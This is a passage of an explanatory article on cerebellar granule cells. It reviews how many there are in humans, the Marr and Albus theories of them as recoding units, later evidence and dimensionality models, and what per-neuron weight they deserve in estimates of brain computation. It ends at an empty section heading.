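# Cerebellar granule cells as simple recoding units, and how much each should count in estimates of brain computation

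## What a granule cell is and why its complexity matters

Cerebellar granule cells are small excitatory neurons in the cerebellum, the tightly folded structure at the back of the brain, below the cerebral hemispheres. They are the most numerous kind of neuron in the brain. The human cerebellum makes up about a tenth of the brain's mass but contains four fifths of its neurons, by the most widely cited count, and nearly all of those are granule cells. The cerebellum is known to help with coordination, balance and learning movements, and recent work has also linked it to language, emotion and other mental functions.

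A neuron receives signals on its dendrites, which are short branches near the cell body, and sends signals down a single long fibre, the axon. The signal is a spike, a brief electrical pulse that the cell fires when its inputs push its voltage past a threshold. An axon contacts the next cell at a synapse, which either excites or inhibits that cell. Neuroscientists disagree about how much processing a granule cell does between receiving its inputs and firing a spike. In theories from around 1970, David Marr and James Albus took the cell to be a simple unit that adds up a few inputs and fires if the sum is large enough. Others think each cell does much more. The answer matters to anyone who estimates the brain's computing power by counting neurons, because most of the neurons counted are granule cells.

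### The cell and its inputs

The body of a granule cell is only 5 to 10 micrometres across, roughly a tenth of the width of a human hair. *Recent advances in understanding the mechanisms of cerebellar granule cell development* (Lackey, Heck and Sillitoe, 2018) reports that a cell typically has three to five dendrites, four on average, each 12 to 20 micrometres long. Each dendrite ends in a small claw that receives one input, usually from the swollen ending (a rosette) of a mossy fibre, an axon that brings signals into the cerebellum from the rest of the nervous system. A granule cell therefore receives input from about four mossy fibres and makes all of these contacts within about 20 micrometres of its body. A large neuron in the cerebral cortex, by contrast, has thousands of synapses spread over a branching tree of dendrites.

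The claws of many granule cells surround a single rosette, and the axon tips of Golgi cells, which are inhibitory neurons, reach into the same cluster. Anatomists call this junction a glomerulus. A granule cell therefore receives excitation and inhibition at nearly the same place, at the tips of its dendrites.

### The path of a signal

A spike arriving along a mossy fibre excites the claws of many granule cells at each rosette. A granule cell fires if enough of its four inputs are active at nearly the same time and the Golgi cells are not inhibiting it too strongly. Its axon climbs out of the granular layer, passes the bodies of the Purkinje cells and splits into a T. The two arms form the parallel fibre, which is about 6 millimetres long on average, or 600 to 1,200 times the width of the granule cell's body.

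Parallel fibres excite Purkinje cells, the large neurons that are the main recipients of granule cell output. Each Purkinje cell receives input from a very large number of parallel fibres, and Purkinje axons carry the only output of the cerebellar cortex. Nearly all of these axons go to the cerebellar nuclei, clusters of neurons deeper in the cerebellum that send signals on to the rest of the brain. Parallel fibres also run past the dendrites of Golgi cells. Lackey and colleagues point out that this puts Golgi cells in an ideal position to respond to the same granule cells that they inhibit. This creates a feedback loop in which more granule cell activity leads to more inhibition of granule cells.

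The wiring varies slightly across the cerebellum. In the rear part, which handles signals about balance, small excitatory neurons called unipolar brush cells relay and amplify some of the input before it reaches the granule cells. In regions concerned with balance and eye movement, branches of Purkinje axons inhibit granule cells directly.

Climbing fibres are a separate input that bypasses the granule cells, contacts the Purkinje cells and carries the signal that guides learning. *50 years since the Marr, Ito, and Albus models of the cerebellum* (Kawato, Ohmae and colleagues, 2020) compares three early accounts of that signal. Marr considered it a teaching signal, the physiologist Masao Ito an error signal, and Albus the unconditioned stimulus of a conditioning experiment, such as the puff of air that makes an animal blink. All three put the learning at the synapses between parallel fibres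 and Purkinje cells.

Kawato and colleagues write the output of a Purkinje cell as a weighted sum, y = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the activity of parallel fibre i and wᵢ is the strength of its synapse. On Ito's account, the synapse then changes by

Δwᵢ = −k (CF − CF₀) xᵢ

where CF is the firing rate of the climbing fibre, CF₀ is its resting rate (around one spike a second) and k is a positive constant. If the climbing fibre fires above its resting rate, the active parallel fibres lose strength. If it falls silent, they gain. The last term, xᵢ, is where the granule cells come in. A synapse changes only if its own parallel fibre was active, so a Purkinje cell can learn to treat two situations differently only if the granule cells respond differently to them. That is why theorists care so much about what a granule cell does with its four inputs.

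### How many granule cells there are for each mossy fibre

The circuit spreads the activity of relatively few mossy fibres over far more granule cells. How far it spreads depends on two quantities besides the four claws: the number of rosettes that one mossy fibre makes (r) and the number of claws that share one rosette (c). With M mossy fibres and G granule cells, the total number of claws is 4G if one counts by cells, and M × r × c if one counts by fibres. The two must be equal, so

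G / M = r × c / 4.

If each mossy fibre had 10 rosettes and each rosette contacted 40 claws (values chosen for easy arithmetic), then with four claws per granule cell there would be 100 granule cells per fibre but only 10 per rosette. These ratios are easy to confuse. The ratio per fibre is the one that matters for recoding, because all the rosettes of one fibre carry the same spikes and so add places to connect but no new information. A quoted ratio therefore means little without knowing whether it refers to fibres or rosettes, and in which species.

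### How many granule cells a human has

Estimates of the number of granule cells in the human cerebellum range from about 50 billion to 109 billion. Anatomists count the cells in a sample and scale up, and they have two main ways of doing this.

Andersen, Korbo and Pakkenberg (1992), in *A quantitative study of the human cerebellum with unbiased stereological techniques*, estimated cell numbers from slices of the brains of five elderly men. They calculated the volume of each layer from its area on evenly spaced slices (the Cavalieri method), and the density of cells by counting them as the microscope's focus moved down through a known depth of tissue (the optical disector). They estimated that there were 101 billion granule cells, compared with 30.5 million Purkinje cells. A follow-up from the same laboratory covered 19 men aged 19 to 84. It multiplied the volume of the granule cell layer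 by the density of granule cells to get 109 billion, according to *Number of granule cells in cerebellum*, an entry in BioNumbers, Harvard's database of biological quantities. The follow-up found no overall loss of granule cells with age, although the front lobe of the cerebellum lost a large share of them, according to a review by Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex*.

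Stereology has the advantage of assuming nothing about the shape, size or arrangement of the cells. But the person at the microscope must be able to recognise every cell in the sample and, as Walløe and colleagues note, the calculation must allow for any shrinkage of the tissue during preparation. *Cell Densities in the Mouse Brain*, a systematic review, reports that estimates for mouse granule cells vary markedly, possibly because the cells are so small and tightly packed that they are hard to tell apart.

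The isotropic fractionator avoids the packing problem by destroying the tissue. In *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain*, Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009) ground up the brains of four men, aged 50 to 71, in a detergent solution that breaks cells open but leaves their nuclei whole. They shook the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, stained the DNA, counted nuclei in small samples under a microscope and scaled the counts up to the full volume. They then used an antibody against NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, to find what fraction of the nuclei came from neurons. The cerebellum had an average of 69.03 billion neurons (standard deviation 6.65 billion), which was 80% of the 86 billion in the whole brain. The antibody does not mark Purkinje cells, but there are only about 30 million of them, and 69 billion is close to the number of granule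 cells.

The figure of 50 billion is older. Kawato and colleagues give it in a table that draws largely on a book Ito published in 1984, and it still appears in articles such as *Small but Mighty*, which discusses misunderstandings about the cerebellum and gives the number as "over 50 billion neurons". In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) traced another old estimate, 70 billion granule cells, to a 1975 study, but found no original source for the familiar claim that the whole brain has 100 billion neurons. None of the senior neuroscientists in an informal survey could supply one either.

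The two modern methods differ by 30 or 40 billion cells. The antibody may miss some granule cells, but that could explain only part of the gap, because Azevedo and colleagues counted 85 billion nuclei of every kind in the cerebellum, still fewer than the 101 billion granule cells counted by stereology. Either grinding the tissue loses nuclei, or stereology overcounts, or the two groups of men really did differ.

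Small samples make it hard to choose between these estimates. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) uses data from four brains to calculate a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the average number of neurons in a man's whole brain. The same calculation for the cerebellum alone gives roughly 58 to 80 billion. For the five men studied by Andersen and colleagues, it gives about 85 to 117 billion, if their published coefficient of variation describes the spread between brains. The two cerebellar intervals do not overlap, so chance in the choice of brains is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Some error in one or both methods seems more probable.

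Counts made with the fractionator also vary between studies. Andrade-Moraes, Oliveira-Pinto and colleagues (2013), in *Cell number changes in Alzheimer's disease relate to dementia*, used it on the brains of elderly women, including five with no cognitive impairment. Goriely calculates that those five had an average of 67 billion neurons in the whole brain, with a confidence interval of 61 to 73 billion, which barely touches the interval for the men. The cerebellum held 77.5% to 79.8% of the neurons in this study, which works out to 52 to 54 billion. That is close to Ito's old figure, though probably by coincidence.

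Sex and age are unlikely to explain the gap between these women and the four men. Oliveira-Pinto, Andrade-Moraes and colleagues (2016), in *Do age and sex impact on the absolute cell numbers*, used the same method to count cells in 31 cerebella from men and women between 25 and 92 years old, and found no difference between the sexes and no decline with age. That leaves ordinary variation between people, or something in the procedure. Goriely lists the landmarks used in dissection and the delay between death and fixing the tissue among the possible causes, and concludes that nobody really knows how many neurons the human brain has.

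*The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016) describes the method as validated, and *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025) answers criticism of the method's sample sizes and limitations. Herculano-Houzel and Lent developed the method together. That is no reason to dismiss their case, but a comparison of both methods on the same cerebella by an independent laboratory would be more persuasive.

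An uncertainty of a factor of two is tolerable when estimating computation. The calculations that follow use a range of 50 to 110 billion granule cells, with 70 billion as the single value. That value is closer to the fractionator estimate, mainly because the same method also provides a count for the rest of the brain.

### What comes from animals

Post-mortem tissue can be used to count cells but not to record their spikes, so nearly all physiological data on granule cells come from rodents and cats. Most arguments about what a human granule cell computes assume that it works much as a mouse's does. This is reasonable because mammals share the same basic circuit plan, but there is at least one known exception.

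Kim, Cherskov and colleagues (2026), in *Human-specific features of the cerebellum and ZP2-regulated synapse development*, compared gene activity in single nuclei from the cerebellar cortex of adult humans, chimpanzees, macaques and marmosets. Human granule cells stood out for ZP2, a protein better known for binding sperm at the coat of the egg. In their experiments, mossy fibres from the pons, which relays signals from the cerebral cortex, caused human granule cells to produce ZP2. The protein then reduced the amount of synaptic protein in the glomeruli where those fibres end, as well as the electrical activity of cerebellar neurons.

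This is a difference in how strongly the inputs drive the cell, at least along one pathway. It gives no reason to think that human granule cells have more dendrites or combine their inputs by a different rule. It does suggest some caution in applying exact values from mice to humans, such as how many of the four inputs must be active before the cell fires.

### The per-neuron multiplier

Estimating brain computation from neurons requires deciding how much arithmetic each neuron is equivalent to. The usual starting point is the simple unit of an artificial neural network, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and applies one nonlinear function. With four inputs, this takes about ten elementary operations per update. The unit's operation count is then scaled by a per-neuron multiplier to allow for what a real neuron does. A multiplier of 1 means that the simple unit captures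 everything that matters about the cell, while 1,000 means that doing the cell's work would take a thousand times as much arithmetic.

Because granule cells are so numerous, the multiplier that an estimate assigns to them can largely determine the total. Azevedo and colleagues found about 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these gets a multiplier of 1,000 and that every neuron starts from the same base amount of computation. If the 70 billion granule cells also get 1,000, the brain comes to 87,000 billion simple units. If they get 1, it comes to about 17,000 billion, which is smaller by a factor of five. With 50 billion granule cells the factor would be about four, and with 110 billion it would be between seven and eight, so the uncertainty in the cell counts matters less than the choice of multiplier.

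Marr and Albus's theory suggests a multiplier of about 1 for the granule cell. Physiologists who see more processing inside the cell have reason to use a higher one. Someone who counts synapses instead of cells would give each neuron with four inputs very little weight compared with one that has thousands, however many four-input neurons there are.

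## Marr and Albus: granule cells as detectors of input combinations

A Purkinje cell that added up mossy fibre signals directly would have trouble telling similar situations apart. Suppose it received input from 100 mossy fibres and learned a pattern by strengthening the synapses of the 20 active fibres. An unlearned pattern that shared 10 of those fibres would then produce half the full response. After the cell had learned ten random patterns of 20 fibres each, about 89% of its synapses would be strong, and it would respond to almost any pattern.

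Marr (1969), in *A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex*, proposed that granule cells solve this problem by making patterns less alike before they reach the Purkinje cell. In his theory, the cerebellum learns movements through practice. Each climbing fibre carries an instruction for one small piece of a movement, and the mossy fibres carry information about the context in which it arrives. The Purkinje cell gradually learns to recognise that context, which can then trigger the piece of movement without an instruction from the rest of the brain.

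### Codons

Marr used the word codon for a small subset of the mossy fibres active at one time. A granule cell fires when enough of its inputs are active together, so each cell detects only certain codons. For instance, if a cell has four inputs and a threshold of three, any three of the four form a codon that can fire it.

Recoding a pattern into codons reduces overlap for a simple combinatorial reason. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. A pattern with L active fibres contains C(L, R) codons of size R. If a second pattern of the same size shares W of those fibres, the two have C(W, R) codons in common. The shared fraction is therefore

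C(W, R) / C(L, R) ≈ (W / L)ᴿ,

where the approximation holds when the numbers of fibres are large. Two patterns that share half of their active fibres share about 25% of their codons of size two, 12% of those of size three and 6% of those of size four. The method works less well on patterns that are nearly identical. At 90% overlap, the two still share 66% of their codons of size four.

Marr applied this to the anatomy of the cat, which he took mostly from a 1967 book by John Eccles, Masao Ito and János Szentágothai. He gave each granule cell an average of 4.5 inputs, with a range of one to seven. About 200,000 parallel fibres contact each Purkinje cell, and he estimated that about 7,000 mossy fibres can influence it through them. For a single Purkinje cell, the expansion from mossy fibres to parallel fibres is therefore only about 29 to 1. The ratio for the whole cerebellum is much higher,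 because each mossy fibre also feeds many granule cells that never contact that Purkinje cell.

### Separation and the number of cells it takes

The example of 100 mossy fibres shows the drawback of separating patterns. Two patterns each have 20 active fibres and share 10 of them, an overlap of 50%. Each granule cell has four inputs picked at random from the 100 and at first fires only if all four are active.

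There are C(100, 4) = 3,921,225 possible sets of four inputs. The first pattern fires the cells whose inputs all lie among its 20 active fibres. That is C(20, 4) = 4,845 sets, or about 0.12% of cells. A cell responds to both patterns only if all its inputs lie among the 10 shared fibres, which is true of C(10, 4) = 210 sets. The overlap between the two groups of active cells is 210 / 4,845, or about 4%. (The approximation gives 6% because it ignores the fact that each choice uses up a fibre.)

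Now let three active inputs be enough. The first pattern fires every cell with exactly three active inputs, C(20, 3) × 80 = 91,200 sets, as well as the 4,845 with four. That makes 96,045 sets, or about 2.5% of cells. A cell can respond to both patterns in three ways:

- All four of its inputs are shared fibres (210 sets).
- Three are shared and the fourth is any other fibre (120 × 90 = 10,800 sets).
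- Two are shared, one is active only in the first pattern and one only in the second (45 × 10 × 10 = 4,500 sets).

The total is 15,510, so the overlap is about 16%. The same counting gives the results for lower thresholds.

| Active inputs needed to fire | Cells active in each pattern | Overlap between the active groups | Cells needed for 500 to be active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.12% | 4% | 405,000 |
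| 3 of 4 | 2.5% | 16% | 20,400 |
| 2 of 4 | 18% | 39% | 2,800 |
| 1 of 4 | 60% | 72% | 840 |

The last column uses 500 active cells because Marr thought a Purkinje cell needed at least that many to classify a pattern reliably. Raising the threshold from three to four cuts the overlap by a factor of about four but takes 20 times as many cells. In the theory, this is why there are so many granule cells. The bottom row shows that cells that fire in response to any single input make the two patterns more alike than they were before.

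A fifth or sixth input would allow still finer separation but require still more resources. Marr argued that four or five was the most economical number, and later work has examined this question much more fully.

### Setting the threshold and storing patterns

A fixed threshold would fail when the amount of mossy fibre activity changed. Marr calculated that with 500 of the 7,000 mossy fibres active, about 8,100 of the 200,000 granule cells would fire at a threshold of two, and about 500 at a threshold of three. With only 100 fibres active, about four cells would fire at a threshold of three, far too few to represent anything.

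Marr therefore proposed that Golgi cells adjust the threshold. A Golgi cell has one set of dendrites that parallel fibres excite and another among the mossy fibre endings. The second set provides a quick estimate of how much input is arriving, which feedback from the parallel fibres then corrects. More input leads to more inhibition, so a granule cell needs more active inputs to fire. Under this scheme, between 500 and 9,000 of the 200,000 granule cells respond to any one input. With fewer than about 100 active mossy fibres, the threshold may have to drop to one active input, and Marr accepted that the system would then discriminate poorly.

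Learning happens one step later, at the synapses between parallel fibres and Purkinje cells. If a parallel fibre is active within roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds of the climbing fibre, its synapse becomes stronger. For his calculations, Marr assumed that the synapse goes from no effect to full strength in a single step. After learning, the Purkinje cell should fire only if nearly all the active parallel fibres have strong synapses. This requires measuring how many parallel fibres are active in total. Marr assigned that role to the basket and stellate cells, inhibitory neurons that sample the parallel fibres and inhibit the Purkinje cell in proportion to the number active.

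The storage capacity follows from how quickly the synapses fill up. If each pattern strengthens n of the 200,000 synapses at random, the fraction still weak after x patterns is

(1 − n / 200,000)ˣ.

Marr required the fraction of a Purkinje cell's parallel fibre synapses that remain weak to stay above 0.3. At that limit, about 70% of the synapses activated by an unfamiliar pattern are strong by chance, compared with all of those activated by a learned pattern, so the cell can still distinguish the two. A Purkinje cell could then store 480 patterns if each used 500 parallel fibres, 240 if each used 1,000, and only 11 if each used 20,000. Marr's overall estimate was about 200. He wanted few granule cells active because doubling the number roughly halves the capacity.

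Tyrrell and Willshaw (1992), in *Cerebellar Cortex*, tested the scheme in a full-scale computer simulation with one Purkinje cell, 200,000 granule cells and 13,000 mossy fibres (nearly twice Marr's estimate). They found that a capacity of 200 patterns was the right order of magnitude, although the simulated capacity was lower and the behaviour more random than Marr had expected. Some of his assumptions also conflicted with the anatomy. The simulation supports the claim that such a circuit could learn, but it cannot show that the cerebellum works this way.

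### Albus and the perceptron

James Albus, an engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, independently reached a similar theory through machine learning. In *A Theory of Cerebellar Function*, Albus (1971) compared the cerebellum to the perceptron, an early neural network designed by Frank Rosenblatt. A perceptron has a layer of sensory cells, a layer of association cells that combine their signals, and a response cell. The response cell adds up the association cells' signals through adjustable weights and fires if the total passes a threshold. In the cerebellum, mossy fibres correspond to the sensory cells, granule cells to the association cells, and the Purkinje cell to the response cell.

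A response cell on its own cannot learn certain distinctions. For example, it cannot learn to fire when exactly one of two inputs is active and stay silent when both or neither are. Each input alone must push it past the threshold, so the two together push it even further, whatever the weights. But if another cell fires only when both inputs are active, a large negative weight from that cell can keep the response cell silent in that case. Albus illustrated this with five association cells, arranged so that each of the four possible input combinations activated a different group, which made setting the weights trivial.

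Taken to its limit, this idea would give every possible input pattern its own association cell, and the response cell could then learn any classification. But N on-off inputs would require 2ᴺ association cells, which is about a million for 20 inputs and an impossible number for 7,000. The system would also be unable to generalise, because no two patterns would share an association cell. Albus proposed a compromise he called expansion recoding, in which N inputs feed 100N association cells and only about 1% of those are active at a time.

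There are more than 100ᴺ ways to choose N active cells out of 100N, compared with 2ᴺ possible input patterns, so the inputs can be given very different codes. The recoding adds no information, since 2ᴺ inputs can produce at most 2ᴺ outputs, and Albus admitted that he could not say how much the extra possible codes improve recognition. He was more definite that the recoding speeds learning, because if each association cell takes part in only 1% of patterns, a change made for one pattern rarely disturbs another.

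Albus also ran a small simulation with 20 mossy fibres and 2,000 granule cells, in which Golgi feedback held activity to about 1%. Two very similar inputs produced granule cell patterns that were alike in some respects but easy to distinguish in others. He gave no figure for the overlap, so the simulation illustrates the idea but gives little measure of its benefit.

The Golgi cells in his version work as an automatic volume control. Let M be the average firing rate of the mossy fibres, P that of the parallel fibres and I that of the Golgi cells. Then

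P = g(M − I + S) and I = h(KM + P),

where g and h are the gains of the granule and Golgi cells, S is the granule cells' spontaneous activity and K is the strength of the Golgi cells' mossy fibre input relative to their parallel fibre input. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

dP/dM = g(1 − hK) / (1 + gh).

If hK equals 1, the average parallel fibre rate stays the same when the mossy fibres fire more. If hK has another value, the feedback term gh still keeps the change small. Albus guessed gains of about 100 for both cell types. With those gains and no direct mossy fibre input to the Golgi cells, P would rise by only about a hundredth of any rise in M. The pattern of active cells can still change completely while their number stays nearly constant.

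### Where the two theories differ

Marr and Albus agreed about the granule cells but not about how the synapses between parallel fibres and Purkinje cells change when the climbing fibre fires. Marr proposed that they strengthen, and Albus that they weaken. Albus based his view partly on physiology. A climbing fibre's burst makes the Purkinje cell fire and then pause for 15 to 30 milliseconds, and he took the pause to be the response that the cell learns. In his theory, if the cell fires too early, towards the end of the pause, that spike serves as an error signal and weakens the synapses that caused it.

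Albus's other reason for having learning weaken synapses, rather than strengthen them, was stability. If joint activity strengthens a synapse, the stronger synapse produces more activity, which strengthens it further, until long practice has driven every synapse to its maximum. Weakening slows down by itself, because a weak synapse contributes less to the next error. Albus thought this fitted the observation that skills keep improving with practice and do not turn into a general response to everything.

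The theories also differ in how many patterns a Purkinje cell can classify. Albus estimated about 200,000, a thousand times Marr's figure. He let the parallel fibre synapses on basket and stellate cells learn as well, so that a parallel fibre's net effect on a Purkinje cell could move in either direction. He then used a mathematical result that a perceptron with such weights can classify about twice as many patterns as it has weights. In a later comparison of the theories in *Cerebellar Models of Associative Memory* (Raugh, 1989), Albus attributed the gap to this difference in the learning rule. The two figures also measure different things, since Marr's is an estimate for on-off synapses that each change once and Albus's is close to a theoretical ceiling for finely adjustable weights. Neither difference changes what a granule cell does.

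### What one granule cell has to do

In both theories, a granule cell sums its inputs and compares the sum with a threshold, which takes very few operations. In Marr's version the inputs are on or off and all count equally, so four inputs take three additions and one comparison. The simple unit takes about ten operations because it also multiplies inputs by weights. The Golgi cells set the threshold for thousands of granule cells at once, so setting it adds little computation per granule cell.

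Marr also argued that granule cells have no need to learn through adjustable synapses with mossy fibres. Each granule cell contacts at least 300 Purkinje cells, and each of those learns about 200 patterns. About 60,000 patterns would therefore draw on the same granule cell, and nearly all of its synapses would end up strengthened. The argument assumes that synapses can only grow stronger, and it is much less convincing if they can also weaken.

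The circuit's power therefore comes entirely from having many cells with different combinations of inputs, which is the strongest theoretical reason for a per-neuron multiplier of about 1. But Marr and Albus assumed that a granule cell sums its inputs and applies a threshold, and then showed that a very large number of such cells would be useful, so real granule cells could do more than the theory requires.

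Several predictions follow from the two papers:

- Parallel fibre synapses on Purkinje cells change under the control of the climbing fibre. Marr predicted strengthening and Albus weakening.
- Synapses between mossy fibres and granule cells stay fixed. Marr thought it likely that no other synapses in the cerebellum learn either, whereas Albus expected learning on basket and stellate cells too.
- Few granule cells are active together. Marr's limit was one in 20 within any period of about 50 milliseconds. Albus predicted 1% or less, at a nearly constant level.
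- Active parallel fibres are scattered apparently at random in an awake animal, and do not fire in coordinated beams.
- A Golgi cell follows whichever of its two sets of dendrites receives the stronger input, and does not add them together. This was Marr's prediction alone.

### The theory after fifty years

Two reviews from 2020 compare these predictions with half a century of experiments. Kawato, Ohmae and colleagues wrote one, and Sanger, Yamashita and Kawato wrote the other, *Expansion coding and computation in the cerebellum*. Both defend the core of the theory, but they are not independent assessments, because Terence Sanger and Mitsuo Kawato co-wrote both.

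The reviews consider it confirmed that climbing fibres control learning, with the synapses weakening when the climbing fibre is active, as in Ito's rule. Kawato and colleagues report a consensus that these changes are necessary for several kinds of motor learning. They also estimate that the human cerebellum has about 10 trillion of these synapses, 50 times as many as all its other adjustable synapses combined, so it was reasonable for the early theories to concentrate on them. The expansion is also real, with about 250 million mossy fibres feeding 50 billion granule cells, a ratio of 200 granule cells to each mossy fibre.

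Albus correctly predicted that the synapses weaken during learning. Marr had predicted that they strengthen, made this the main test of his theory, and wrote that without it "the theory collapses". Most of the theory survived anyway, because its argument about separating patterns works equally well whether the synapses strengthen or weaken.

The predictions about granule cells have less support. Sanger and colleagues list three and cite evidence against each: that few cells are active at a time, that different situations activate groups with little overlap, and that each cell always computes the same function of its inputs. Imaging studies have found up to about half of the granule cells active together, which would make large overlaps likely, and experiments have shown that the synapses between mossy fibres and granule cells can change. Kawato and colleagues add that under some conditions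 one mossy fibre can make a granule cell fire at a high rate, in proportion to its input. A cell responding this way is relaying a signal rather than detecting a combination. In favour of the theory, they cite evidence that some granule cells combine different senses and respond nonlinearly when the signals coincide.

Both reviews suggest that imaging may exaggerate how many cells are active at once. The method detects calcium with dyes whose signals last for hundreds of milliseconds, while a granule cell combines inputs over only 10 to 30 milliseconds. Kawato and colleagues calculate that if half the cells are active in one frame of a recording made at 30 frames a second, as few as 1.5% might be active in any one millisecond. That is a lower limit, which assumes that each active cell fires once and that the spikes are evenly spread, and it covers a much shorter period than the 50 milliseconds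 in Marr's prediction. If the dye stretched each cell's signal to 300 milliseconds and half the cells appeared active, at least 8% would have been active in an average 50-millisecond period, which is above Marr's limit of 5%. The slow dyes are a good reason to doubt the highest figures, but correcting for them would not bring those figures within his limit.

Sanger and colleagues have a better defence, which is that the theory never needed sparse or fixed activity. They describe a granule cell's firing rate as

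g = σ(b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + b₃m₃ + b₄m₄),

where m₁ to m₄ are the firing rates of its mossy fibres, the b terms are synaptic weights and σ is a nonlinear function. Because σ is nonlinear, the output can depend on products of up to four inputs. A Purkinje cell that adds up many such outputs can approximate complicated smooth functions, such as the forces needed to move an arm with several joints, as well as the yes-or-no decisions that Marr had in mind. Mathematicians use many sets of building-block functions in this way, including sine waves, and most of those are active nearly everywhere.

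Sanger and colleagues tested whether nonlinearity matters in a simulation with 400 mossy fibres, 20,000 granule cells and one Purkinje cell. When the granule cells multiplied their four inputs, the Purkinje cell learned a complicated target function within 2,000 examples. When the granule cells only added their inputs, the Purkinje cell failed to learn it, because the 20,000 sums contained only about 100 independent signals. The test was narrow, because the network was checked only on its training examples and multiplying four inputs is not quite the same as summing and thresholding them. It does show that having many granule cells doesn't help if each one only adds its inputs.

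This defence makes the theory harder to refute because it drops the predictions that experiments had contradicted. It also makes the granule cell slightly more complicated than Marr's, with graded inputs and weights that may change. A cell with these features matches the simple unit exactly, so the revised theory still implies a multiplier of about 1.

Other researchers think the revision does not go far enough. *Challenging Marr's theory of the cerebellum* (2016), a critique on the physiologist Egidio D'Angelo's laboratory website, argues that the granular layer does more than separate patterns, recode them and regulate their strength. It argues that the timing of spikes is itself a code and that the connections are more organised than random wiring.

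Kawato and colleagues suggest instead that the theory may fit some regions better than others. Much of the contradictory evidence comes from older parts of the cerebellum in animals that were under anaesthesia or had lost the use of the cerebral cortex. From brain scans, they estimate that the expansion is about four times greater in the human cerebellar hemispheres than in the vermis, the older strip along the midline. The hemispheres have 11.4 times as much grey matter as the vermis but less than 2.8 times the cross-section of incoming fibres. They assume that the fibres are equally thick in both regions. A higher ratio would make recoding more useful in the hemispheres, but confirming that it happens there would take recordings from awake animals.

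## Why about four inputs may be the best number

Marr thought that four or five inputs per granule cell were the most economical number, but he had no general way of measuring how much a given wiring pattern helps a Purkinje cell to learn. Theorists have since developed several such measures and used them to compare networks that differ mainly in how many inputs each granule cell receives. Most of these comparisons favour a small number, which suggests that four dendrites are about right for a granule cell's job.

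### Measuring dimensionality

If two granule cells always fire together, the second gives a Purkinje cell no extra information. A population's dimensionality is the number of independent directions in which its activity varies. Redundant cells do not add to it, so it can be much smaller than the number of cells.

The calculation starts from the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of cells varies together. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, give the amount of variation along each independent direction. The usual measure of dimensionality is

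d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

Suppose that two cells each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of r. The eigenvalues are 1 + r, for the direction in which both cells rise together, and 1 − r, for the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The formula gives

d = 4 / [(1 + r)² + (1 − r)²] = 2 / (1 + r²).

Two uncorrelated cells have a dimensionality of 2, two cells with a correlation of 0.5 have 1.6, and two identical cells have 1. If a third cell has the same correlation r with each of the others, the eigenvalues are 1 + 2r, 1 − r and 1 − r, and the dimensionality is d = 3 / (1 + 2r²). At a correlation of 0.5, d is 2, so the third cell adds only 0.4.

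For M cells of equal variance, the same algebra gives

d = M / [1 + (M − 1)q],

where q is the average squared correlation between pairs of cells. However many cells there are, d cannot exceed 1/q. If q is 0.01, a billion cells have no more than 100 dimensions. Adding granule cells therefore helps only as long as they differ from each other, and the number of inputs matters because it determines how often two cells share a mossy fibre.

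### Many cells with few inputs, or few cells with many

In *Optimal Degrees of Synaptic Connectivity*, Litwin-Kumar, Harris and colleagues (2017) used dimensionality to work out how many inputs each cell should have. In their model, each granule cell receives signals from K randomly chosen mossy fibres, adds them up and responds if the sum passes a threshold. With realistic values for the cerebellum, dimensionality was highest at about the number of inputs that anatomists observe. The same was true of Kenyon cells, which do a similar job in the fruit fly's smell system and have about seven inputs each.

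A simplified version of the model shows why such an optimum exists. It has 7,000 mossy fibres, Marr's estimate for one Purkinje cell, and their firing rates vary independently along a bell curve. Each granule cell weights its K inputs equally and has a threshold that their sum exceeds 10% of the time. The table gives the resulting dimensionality, first with no limit on the number of granule cells and then with a fixed total of 800,000 connections, enough for 200,000 cells with four inputs each.

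| Inputs per cell | Dimensionality, unlimited cells | Cells that 800,000 connections allow | Dimensionality with those cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,000 | 800,000 | 6,900 |
| 2 | 28,000 | 400,000 | 26,000 |
| 4 | 41,000 | 200,000 | 34,000 |
| 5 | 44,000 | 160,000 | 34,000 |
| 8 | 49,000 | 100,000 | 33,000 |
| 16 | 52,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| 100 | 24,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 |

A cell with one input just copies a mossy fibre, so the dimensionality cannot exceed the number of fibres. With more inputs, pairs of cells share a fibre more often, but each shared fibre makes up a smaller part of either cell's total, and these two effects nearly cancel. The threshold favours more inputs because it shrinks weak correlations by a larger proportion than strong ones. If two cells share one of four inputs, the correlation is 0.25 between their sums but only about 0.10 between their outputs. Most of the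 gain from adding inputs comes with the first few.

When each cell has 100 inputs, the average pair of cells shares more than one fibre, and the activity of all the cells tends to rise and fall with total mossy fibre activity. That is why the dimensionality in the second column eventually drops. If inhibition subtracted this common signal from every cell, the dimensionality would level off at about 60,000.

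The last column also accounts for wiring. Each connection takes up space and energy, so giving every cell more inputs means having fewer cells. Under this limit the best number is five, but anything from four to eight comes within 5% of the best result. The calculation is therefore a good reason to have a handful of inputs, but it hardly favors four over six.

Adding cells also gives diminishing returns. Doubling the number of four-input cells to 400,000 would raise the dimensionality by only 9%. In *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning*, Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues describe a similar result from earlier models, in which dimensionality levels off as the expansion approaches 30 granule cells per mossy fibre. This ratio is close to Marr's 29 to 1 for a single Purkinje cell.

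Litwin-Kumar and colleagues found that dense wiring is better than sparse wiring if a teaching signal can adjust the input synapses. The cell can then strengthen useful inputs and silence the rest, which a cell with fixed weights can't do. This fits the contrast between granule cells and Purkinje cells, since each Purkinje cell has about 200,000 adjustable inputs and a climbing fibre to guide the adjustments. It also means that four inputs would be a strange design for a cell whose main job was to learn.

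### Making activity sparse without losing information

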